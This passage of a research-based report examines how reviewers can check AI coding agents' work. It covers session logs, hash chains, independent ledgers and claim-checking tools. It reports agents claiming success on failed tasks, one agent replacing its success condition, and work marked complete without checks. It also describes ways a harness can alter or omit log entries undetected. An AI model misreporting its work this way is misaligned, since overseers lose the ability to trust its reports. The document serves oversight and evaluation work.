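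Sharma's comparison is the most direct evidence that enforcement improves compliance as well as recording it. Compliance with the same instructions was 67.0% when they were given as text and 88.3% when automatic checks reported violations and the agent could correct them. Rearranging the text may help less. According to Dhuri, McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the structure of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance, though compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

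### One rule file and four agents

Dhuri tested whether a rule file changes an agent's work, and archived the hypotheses and analysis program online before the runs. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small web applications under three conditions: no rule file, a 278-word rule file, and a neutral file of about the same length. The models were recent and included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

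The main comparison counted coding faults that the file forbids, such as using imprecise decimal numbers for money. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the code. Dhuri read each one without knowing which condition it came from and judged them all to be false alarms. Each pair in the comparison was the same agent working on the same application with and without the file. All 56 pairs tied because no condition had any confirmed faults. A reviewer of these code changes could fairly conclude that the agents had avoided the faults, but the file may not have been the reason.

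Another registered comparison tested whether the file would lower the pass rate on hidden tests of the tasks themselves by more than five percentage points. Over the 56 pairs, the rate fell by 7.7 points on average, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval, 2.6 to 13.4 points, included the five-point limit. Almost all of the drop came from Codex, whose average pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Without Codex, the drop was 1.3 points.

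Codex lost those points by obeying one of the file's rules, which required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry. The key is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. The file also required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex demanded a key even when the task hadn't mentioned one, so it failed the hidden tests, which never sent one. The 7.7 points therefore measure how well the agents completed the tasks, not how often they broke rules.

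A reviewer can see the extra requirement in Codex's code. But the requirement satisfies a strict reading of one rule and conflicts with another, and the rules file doesn't make clear which rule takes priority. Even an honest claim of "all rules followed" therefore depends on how the reader resolves the conflict.

Dhuri also planned to test whether the file keeps agents away from forbidden actions, such as calling a web address marked off limits. An error in the launch script placed the gate in front of the mock service in every run with the rule file and every run with no file. Dhuri could therefore count attempts, but not how often agents would have succeeded without the gate. Gemini CLI's prepaid credit also ran out, which left 15 runs per condition for each forbidden action instead of 20, too few for a verdict under the registered rules. Codex ran on its default model instead of the registered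 one.

Three further conditions were never run: a rule file written by an agent, rules repeated at every step, and an outdated rule. Dhuri cites a separate experiment on outdated rules by Xu and Wu. In that experiment, Claude Code and Codex followed an old instruction file in about 90% of their choices unless an added sentence directed them to the current code. Codex rewrote existing code to match the old file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

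## What can a session log show someone who was not there?

When a rule leaves no trace in the finished code, the session log is usually the most detailed record a reviewer has of whether the agent followed it. The reviewer can use the log to answer many questions about the run, but with no other record to check it against, they are unlikely to notice what the harness left out.

### What a log entry contains

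The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads agents' logs to check its own safety evaluations. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, such a log contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls it makes and the outputs the tools return. For the refund agent, a simplified entry might look like this:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-06T10:09:31Z",
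 "session": "refund-endpoint-01",
 "tool": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "pytest"},
 "exit_code": 1,
 "output": "2 failed, 212 passed in 38.20s"}
```

A reader can use a series of such entries to recover the order of events, the exact commands, their outputs and the text of each edit. If this entry records the last test run before the agent wrote "All tests pass", the log contradicts that claim.

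Many harnesses write one entry when the model requests an action and another when the action finishes. In the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, so a reader who looked only at the requests would wrongly count those 40 as changes to the code.

A command's log entry also shows only what the program printed, which may be much less than what it did. If the agent runs a script called `check_refunds.py` that reads the whole customer table and prints "ok", the log will contain the script's name and "ok" but no record of the read.

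### Did the agent check its work after the last edit?

A developer returning to an agent's work wants to know what the agent did and whether the work is finished. The order of the log entries helps answer this by showing whether any check came after the final edit.

Khan and Kumar K S measured how often a coding agent finished without checking its last edit. Their sessions all came from the first author's workstation, where GitHub's Copilot agent worked in the VS Code editor between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each lasting from one human message to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They estimate that 23.4% of these ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do lists as completed after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log contains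 no check between the last edit and the "completed" mark.

They defined a check broadly. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks they found. More often the agent ran the changed program (40.3%) or looked at the result in a browser (20.5%). Many episodes that count as checked would therefore fail a rule like R1. A missing check does not mean the code was wrong, though, and a build server may have tested it later without leaving an entry in these logs.

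Khan and Kumar K S needed several attempts to answer even this simple question. The first version of their program for finding checks classified 42.1% of episodes as unchecked. It missed many commands that test whether a program loads, because they did not look like tests. The fourth version classified 25.1% as unchecked but still made mistakes, such as treating a command that copied a script to another machine as running the script.

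The first author then inspected 30 episodes with each label. The label "unchecked" was right in 25 of them and the label "checked" in 29. The final estimate corrects for both kinds of error:

25.1% × 25/30 + 74.9% × 1/30 = 23.4%

One person's sessions with one agent cannot show how common unchecked work is elsewhere. The method is still useful to the shop's reviewer, who can find the last edit in the log and read what follows it.

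### A hash chain with four entries

A reader may worry that someone changed the log after the run. A *hash function* addresses this by turning any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

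h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h_0.

The table shows a chain for four entries from the refund session. Real fingerprints are much longer, and these are invented.

| Entry | Event | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone edits entry 3 and recalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
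| 1 | The agent opens the payment code | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent edits the refund function | b930 | b930 |
| 3 | The agent runs the tests, and 2 of 214 fail | 04da | e617 |
| 4 | The agent reports "All tests pass" | 58f2 | 9ab3 |

Suppose someone changes entry 3 to show that all 214 tests passed. A reader who recalculates its fingerprint gets e617, but the log has 04da, so the reader can tell the entry was changed. If the forger replaces 04da with e617, entry 4's fingerprint no longer matches, because it depended on 04da. The forger then has to change that fingerprint too, from 58f2 to 9ab3, which makes every fingerprint in the log consistent again.

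To catch this forger, someone outside the team needs a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the change. If an auditor received 58f2 at the end of the session, a log that ends in 9ab3 cannot be the original. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has deleted the last entry, which the log alone would not show because the three remaining entries still form a valid chain. A checkpoint can reveal changes only to entries that existed when the auditor received it.

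Without a checkpoint, rewriting the chain takes almost no effort. Khan and Kumar K S built a hash-chained log of 42,398 events from their sessions. When they changed one event in the middle, the verification program detected it. But their prototype wrote the entire chain in 0.45 seconds, so a forger could recalculate every later fingerprint just as quickly. In Zhao's constructed email case, the firm signed and chained its agent's log, but nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint.

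A digital signature makes forgery harder in another way. The writer signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A forger who changes the log but lacks the secret key cannot sign the new fingerprints. If the harness holds the key, though, whoever controls the harness can sign a rewritten log.

Zhao's proof implies that the chain would still verify and the auditor's checkpoint would still match even if the harness had never logged a query to the customer table between entries 2 and 3, or had written a false test result in the first place.

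*Hearsay* tested this with a real harness, the coding tool aider, by adding a hash chain and making aider keep false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, both the 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and the 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

### Sixteen harnesses with no outside record

Such omissions would matter less if harnesses routinely kept a record that an outsider could check. *Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that did. Thirteen had nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log, in which the program adds new entries but does not change earlier ones. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote to the record.

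For this audit, a language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework with an outside record. No person rechecked this property. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code is not public.

Harnesses sometimes leave events out of a log even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call. The saved log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection occurred in 19 of the 28 runs in which GPT-5.5 used SWE-agent, yet each log looked complete and orderly.

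Such a gap could hide an attempt to break R4. If the model had requested customer data in one of the refused calls, the log would not show the request.

These gaps were far less common in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reviewer can therefore expect most logs to be accurate, but cannot identify the inaccurate ones by reading them.

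### Good readers miss altered logs

*Hearsay* ran five harnesses on fourteen small programming tasks to measure what readers can learn from a log. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 logs.

The readers were three models from different companies and a panel of people. They received each log, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final code change, and had to identify the fault the agent was working on. In separate sessions, they had to judge whether someone had altered the log. For this, the researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed a message or output, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passing one), or added a fabricated one.

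| Reader | Identified the fault | Called an altered log altered | Called an unaltered log altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority vote | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

When given only the final code, no model identified the fault in more than 17% of runs. The log is therefore useful for understanding what happened, if it is accurate.

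The researchers regard Claude Sonnet 5 as the best at spotting alterations because Gemini, though it caught more of them, also flagged two in five unaltered logs. Suppose that one log in ten has been altered, a figure invented for illustration. A log that Sonnet calls altered then has about a 52% chance of being altered, compared with only about 18% for a log that Gemini calls altered. A log that Sonnet calls unaltered still has about a 6% chance of being altered, so that result offers some reassurance but does not come close to ruling out a change.

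The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model, given both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to notice.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Sonnet and DeepSeek also read the logs from which aider had left out a model reply, along with faithful logs from the same tasks, and judged whether each was faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged faithful logs more often than incomplete ones, calling 11 of 14 faithful logs and 8 of the incomplete logs unfaithful.

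Invented sentences were easier to detect. When asked whether the log was faithful, Sonnet noticed the invented sentence in all 14 logs that contained one. But when asked only what had happened during the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A reviewer who asks a model to summarize a log is also asking only what happened.

The models also overestimated how much support they had for their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether each rested on anything besides the agent's own words. By the researchers' count, 69% of Sonnet's quotations, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's had such support. The models' own figures were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher, respectively. The researchers' count is itself lenient because it includes tool outputs that the harness copied into its log. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from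 material the harness had not written.

### Comparing the log with a second writer's record

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. *Hearsay* used separate tools to record both activities. A program between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply, and a monitor recorded every program that started and every file that changed. *Hearsay* calls the combined record the *ledger*.

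They then split the session log into small pieces, each of which was one message, one tool call or one tool output, and compared the pieces with the ledger in both directions. If the ledger contains a reply that the log lacks, the harness left it out. If the log contains a sentence that the ledger lacks, somebody added or changed it. A program makes the comparison, so no reader has to judge whether the log looks honest. (Simply giving the ledger to the models as extra reading hardly improved their answers.)

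The researchers tested the method as an auditor would use it, comparing each log with the ledger without an unaltered copy of the log. The right-hand column below shows how many unaltered logs the program wrongly flagged as containing added or changed text.

| Logs | Alterations found | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the original rules |
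| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, tested later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of 1 in 115 is too favorable. The comparison needs a list of exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, and the researchers extended that list after reading the DeepSeek logs. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they fixed every rule before the first log existed, so those results are stronger evidence. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 honest logs, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

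Rules that never flag an honest log might be too loose. To test this, the researchers compared 199 honest logs with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged all of them.

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false text that the program would accept. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the model found it could repeat a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, which worked all 35 times. A one-line correction, which lets each ledger entry support only one passage, stopped this method in the next round. It also caused 2 false alarms in 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

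A harness can also give the same false information to the model and the log. The researchers built one that changed failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them. The false result then appeared in both the log and the ledger's record of the model's messages, so the two records matched. But the monitor on the computer had recorded the test program's exit code, which showed a failure. The monitor's record exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and it raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

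The comparison has limits. The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the ledger holds only its exit code. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet tested the method on sessions that last for days.

All of this depends on preventing the harness from tampering with the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could write to the ledger and reach the network only through the recording program. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehavior, people should treat observability tools, which record and display what agents do, as security-critical infrastructure.

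The team that runs the ledger could still falsify it, but the model's provider stores its own copy of each exchange, which offers some protection. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's version.

### Could a second writer settle R4?

A ledger like this would help the shop with R4, but it records model traffic, programs and changed files. Reading a file or a database table changes nothing, so the ledger may contain no direct trace of the read. What each record would contain depends on how the agent got to the data:

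| How the read happens | Session log | Ledger | Customer database's access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent queries the customer table | The query and its output | The query, and its output once the model receives it | The query |
| The same, but the harness leaves it out of the log | Nothing | The query, and its output once the model receives it | The query |
| A script reads the table and prints "ok" | The script's name and "ok" | The script's name and "ok" | The query |
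| The agent opens a spreadsheet with exported customer data | The file's name and contents | The file's name, and its contents once the model receives them | Nothing |

The ledger and the database's log therefore cover different cases. If the recording program is the only route to the model, the ledger contains everything the model received, so a reviewer could search it for customer names or card numbers to find out whether any reached the model. That search cannot rule out a script that used the data without printing it. The database's log would show such a script reading the database, but it does not record reads of copies, so neither record would reveal a script that read the spreadsheet and printed "ok".

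A file that an agent opens may come from an earlier session. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had written, with a median gap of 8.8 days between the write and the read. If last week's agent exported the customer table to a file with a harmless name, this week's log shows only that the agent opened that file. To find out that it holds customer data, the reviewer has to look at its contents or trace it to the session that created it.

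A log that keeps full outputs also keeps a copy of any sensitive text the agent read. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Agents had repeated such text in their own messages and typed it into commands. The researchers' prototype avoids the problem by storing no message text, commands or outputs. A reviewer can use it to see that a check ran after an edit, but not whether a query's output contained customer data.

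### Would legally required records be enough?

The law may soon require some organizations to keep logs of their AI systems. Zhao examined whether such requirements would settle a claim about an agent. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

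Both duties cover only high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that writes a refund endpoint for an online shop probably belongs to neither group.

Zhao points out that even for a high-risk system, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The quoted duty to make the recording of events possible falls far short of requiring an independent record of every database read. Article 14's aim is also hard to achieve through awareness alone. The *Hearsay* panelists knew that a log might be altered, because they were asked to judge whether it had been, but they still missed most of the alterations.

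The IETF draft standard that Zhao quotes on why a logged confirmation is not an authorization is more specific. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields, so that someone can later reconstruct what an agent did. One field is the action the agent requested, but the required fields don't include the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

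For the refund agent, a record could meet that minimum by including the fact that the agent queried a database but not which table. That record would be useless for checking R4, which allows the agent to query the product catalog but not the customer table. For R3, a record could similarly omit which package the agent installed. OWASP's guidance on agent security does recommend that developers log these details. The IETF draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty, and it leaves each organization to define its own policy and compliance test.

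The shop could instead record the kind of detail found in the sample entries in Zhao's email case. Those entries include the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, and a *correlation identifier*, which lets an auditor match the agent's entry with another system's entry for the same action. The shop's harness could attach such an identifier to every database query, and the database could record it with the name of the table. A reviewer could then compare the two logs query by query. Any query that appears only in the database's log would need an explanation.

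## How does an independent check differ from a self-report?

Zhao's test for a record is who wrote it and who could change it, and the auditor should settle the rule for reaching a verdict before reading any records. For a check on an agent's work, this comes down to three questions:

- Who chose the success condition, and did they choose it before the work began?
- Who ran the check?
- Who could change the condition or the result?

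A check is independent if neither the agent nor its harness is the answer to any of these questions. Many checks meet this condition for only some of the questions.

### Three ways to check R1

R1 requires a full test run on the final commit. As evidence of that run, the refund shop's reviewer might have the agent's statement, test output the agent pasted into the pull request, or a rerun by the build server.

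| | "All tests pass" | Pasted test output | Rerun on the final commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the condition? | The agent, which decides what "all" covers | The agent, which picks the command and the lines to show | The team, if the agent cannot edit the tests or the build settings |
| Who ran the check? | Possibly nobody | The harness, if the output is genuine | The build server |
| Who could change the condition or the result? | The agent | The agent, and anyone who can edit the description | The server's operator |

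Pasted output looks like a record, but the model generates it along with the rest of the pull request description. Even genuine output may come from an earlier commit or leave out the failures. Its main advantage over a bare statement that the tests passed is that it is easier to disprove. If the agent pastes "214 passed" and the suite contains 230 tests, the reviewer knows something is missing.

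The build server fetches the code itself and attaches its result to a commit identifier. The reviewer still has to compare that identifier with the code the shop will use. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code. A build server could have tested that branch and correctly reported a pass.

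A rerun doesn't prove that the agent complied with R1, because the suite can pass on the server even if the agent never ran it. If the shop reworded R1 to require that the full suite pass on the final commit, the rerun would test compliance directly.

If the agent wrote the tests, rerunning them independently checks whether they pass, but not whether they reflect the rule correctly, because the agent may have misread the rule when it wrote them. Held-out tests avoid this problem.

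A reviewer who independently checks one rule also learns little about whether the agent followed the others. Voria and colleagues point out that agents tend to follow an instruction either always or never, so a reviewer who happens to check only the instructions an agent follows will miss the ones it ignores.

### Failures that agents report as successes

A developer compared agents' reports with an independent check in a small experiment and published the results in a forum post. The tasks involved operating web pages, not writing code. For each task, the developer set a success condition in advance and hid it from the agent. For a login task, the condition was that the page showed a "Logout" link. When the agent stopped, a program checked whether the page met the condition and recorded the agent's claim separately.

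Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted four tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. The agents never reported a failure, but the program found that only 64 runs had succeeded. In 91 others, the agent reported success although it had failed, and the remaining five ran out of steps before the agent reached a conclusion.

Every successful run produced a claim of success, but so did 91 of the 96 unsuccessful runs (95%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.00 / 0.95, or about 1.05. A reviewer would give a run a 40% chance of having succeeded before reading the report and 41% after. Among the runs that ended with a report, the ratio is exactly 1, so the report doesn't help a reviewer tell successful runs from unsuccessful ones.

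One person wrote the program, ran the experiment and checked the results, and nobody else has repeated it. The rates also varied widely by task. Both models passed every login run, while gpt-oss-120b failed all 20 runs of a counting task. When the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may report conspicuous failures much more readily than subtle ones, which would make self-reports more useful for some kinds of failure than for others.

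Separate runs with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, show why it matters to set the success condition in advance. In one run, the agent logged in and correctly took the Logout link as a sign of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out. Its final report cited the Login link, now back on the page, as proof that the login had worked. The agent had replaced the success condition with one that the page happened to meet, and only the condition set in advance exposed the failure.

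A check that is independent of the agent can still contain mistakes. The experiment can't show how often its hidden check was wrong, because that check defined what counted as success. The developer found five measurement errors in the project's own code, including an analysis script that could only confirm the expected pattern.

### Completion claims compared with the final state

Advani (2026) made the same comparison in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using thousands of runs from two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In AppWorld, they use email, payment and other apps. In both, a program examined the final state of the data to decide whether the task had succeeded, regardless of what the agent said.

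The table covers only runs that failed.

| Setting | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | None |

Advani identified the claims in tau2-bench by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A person who read 200 of the messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. AppWorld agents end by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so no such search was needed there.

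The AppWorld totals are complete enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Agents recorded "success" in 2,014 runs, but only 589 of those had succeeded. Every run marked "fail" had failed. Agents therefore recorded success in all of the successful runs and 76% of the failed ones, which gives a ratio of 1.00 / 0.76, or about 1.3. A recorded success raises the chance that the task succeeded from 24% to 29%. These runs come from two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Advani left out two other designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, because their status was worthless as a self-assessment. The models behind these figures, such as GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may report more accurately.

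On tau2-bench, the share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its failed runs, Qwen often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The low telecoms figure may mean that independent checks also change what agents claim. In that setting, the simulated customer can inspect the state of the service, so the customer can also see whether a fix worked. But there was only one such setting, with 15 false claims in total, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways. Advani presents the effect as a hypothesis.

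A check of the final state can also miss broken rules. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues of runs that an earlier version of tau-bench had scored as successful. Between 27% and 78% of them violated a required procedure, for instance by skipping a policy check. The benchmark was independent of the agents, but its success condition covered only the outcome. A team that wants evidence about R3 needs a success condition that includes the approval.

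### How FaithDetector checks a report against the log

Few reviewers have time to compare every sentence of a work report with a long session log, and a language model can do this for them. Yang and colleagues, whose study found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, built such a tool and called it FaithDetector. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and works in four steps:

1. The model receives the complete report and the session log up to that point, without anything the user or the agent wrote afterwards.
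2. It picks out the claims in the report that the log could confirm or refute.
3. It compares each claim with the log, guided by the patterns the researchers had found in false reports, such as a test result credited to the wrong version of the code.
4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence for its decision.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector found that the saved code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button, and flagged the claim.

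The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had already labeled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material with a single plain request to find unfaithful claims. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims that the tool flagged.

| | Precision | Recall | Out of 100 unfaithful claims | False alarms for every 100 unfaithful claims |
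|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 87 flagged, 13 missed | About 9 |
| Plain request | 78.75% | 59.71% | 60 flagged, 40 missed | About 16 |

About 80% of these claims were faithful, compared with about 97% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common unfaithful claims are. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. If a team's agents were more accurate, with only one unfaithful claim in twenty, about a third of the alarms would be false. For this reason, Zhao recommends comparing any detector with a trivial alternative. A tool that flagged every claim in this test would have 100% recall and about 20% precision, and FaithDetector's results are much better than that.

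FaithDetector raised some false alarms because its standard of evidence was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent before and that the command, which normally creates that file, succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

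FaithDetector is only partly independent by the three questions. A separate model runs the check, and the agent does not choose the condition. But its evidence is the session log, which the harness wrote, so the check has no evidence of anything missing from that log. A separate ledger of the agent's actions would help more with those gaps than a better detector would.

The evidence for FaithDetector also comes from the team that built it. The same researchers described the patterns and labeled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the tool. They recommend using it to guide where a reviewer looks and leaving the decision to a person. They suggest that a detector like this could also supply feedback for training agents, but the agents might then learn to evade it.

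### Judges that credit a confident ending

Asking a model whether an agent completed its task, without making it check individual claims, has worked much less well. Advani gave five models a sample of tau2-bench runs and had them score how likely each run was to have failed. Advani measured their performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64.

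The judges' main mistake was to treat confident language as evidence. Runs whose closing messages contained phrases such as "has been processed" scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of what had happened to the data. Sonnet scored 0.58 with the closing message included and reached its 0.64 only when Advani removed the message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take, did not raise its score above 0.64.

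In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote some admissions of failure as confident reports of success, while the tool calls stayed the same. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 runs each.

A simple program that learned from labeled examples which words accompany false successes did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag only a tenth of the runs, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and it lost much of its accuracy when applied to retail conversations instead of airline ones. It also depends on phrasing, so it offers little protection against an agent that has learned to phrase things differently.

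These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and FaithDetector's results suggest that a current model can do better when it has to find evidence for each claim. The two tests measured different things, so the improvement may come from the newer model, the narrower question, or both. A team that uses a model as a judge can at least withhold the agent's closing message when asking the judge whether the work is complete.

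### A reviewer that can run the code

A model that can run tests doesn't have to rely on the agent's log. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three recent Claude models 90 changes to review that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels, which are based mainly on a stricter set of tests. The models saw the issue and the changed code but no message from the agent that wrote it, and they could run commands and write their own tests.

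Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. The worst, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, accepted 78% of the wrong changes.

Opus, the best reviewer, accepts 94% of correct changes and 45% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is about 2.1. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, an acceptance by Opus raises the chance that a change is correct from 83% to 91%.

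Some of the accepted changes may be mislabeled as wrong. A model examined the stricter tests and judged that the issue did not require the tested behavior for 32 of the 55 changes, and clearly required it for only 6. These rates may therefore understate how well the reviewers performed. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product runs an AI review before every push, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviews look weak.

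At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. In a reviewer's summary, these acceptances look the same as ones that followed a careful test. The reviewer's verdict is also a model's report, so a team that relies on it should keep a log of what the reviewer ran.

### Do a model and its reviewer make the same mistakes?

A reviewer can be outside the agent's control and still miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. If the reviewer also comes from the same model family as the code's author, the two had similar training, and the chance that both miss a fault may be close to the chance that one does. This is a good reason for the shop to give the reviewer the text of R5 along with the refund code.

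Models also tend to be lenient toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when the same action isn't attributed to them. The effect is strongest for actions the model has just generated, as when a coding agent reviews its own pull request at the end of a session.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests whether models from three different companies make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in several hundred pairs where the correct choice was known. On one dataset, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

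Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of the pairs if their errors were unrelated. These models were both wrong on about 5% of the pairs, 7.7 times as often, so when one made a mistake, another usually made it too.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In a group of ten judges built from smaller models, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number was about 3.5. Adding smaller models to a group of leading ones added more independent evidence, but the three leading models still gave the most accurate majority verdicts on that dataset. Being different is therefore not enough reason to replace a good reviewer with a poor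 one.

The judges in this study compared answers rather than reading coding logs, and the study measured errors they share with one another, not with whoever produced the work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model, so the pattern isn't limited to one test. The paper does not identify the cause, which could include unclear instructions as well as similar training.

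*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests a case closer to that of an author and its reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A small model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

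Song's data also illustrate the problem the experiment studied. The program that ran the same-model reviews saved their results to files but kept no raw model output. For one set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the set. The other same-model results remain unverified, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 rests partly on records that nobody can check against the model's raw output.

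No study has settled how much it helps to have a different model review real pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known faults in realistic changes and comparing reviewers from the same, related and unrelated models. It notes that public GitHub records show little about which models wrote and reviewed a change. A colleague who sees an AI approval on the refund pull request may have no way to tell whether the agent's own model gave it.

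## When does evidence that looks complete mislead a human reviewer?

A colleague opens the refund pull request between meetings and sees a clear description, a passing build check, a ticked checklist and an approval. All of these can be accurate even if the code breaks one of the five rules. The colleague may miss the violation by treating a record about one thing as evidence about another.

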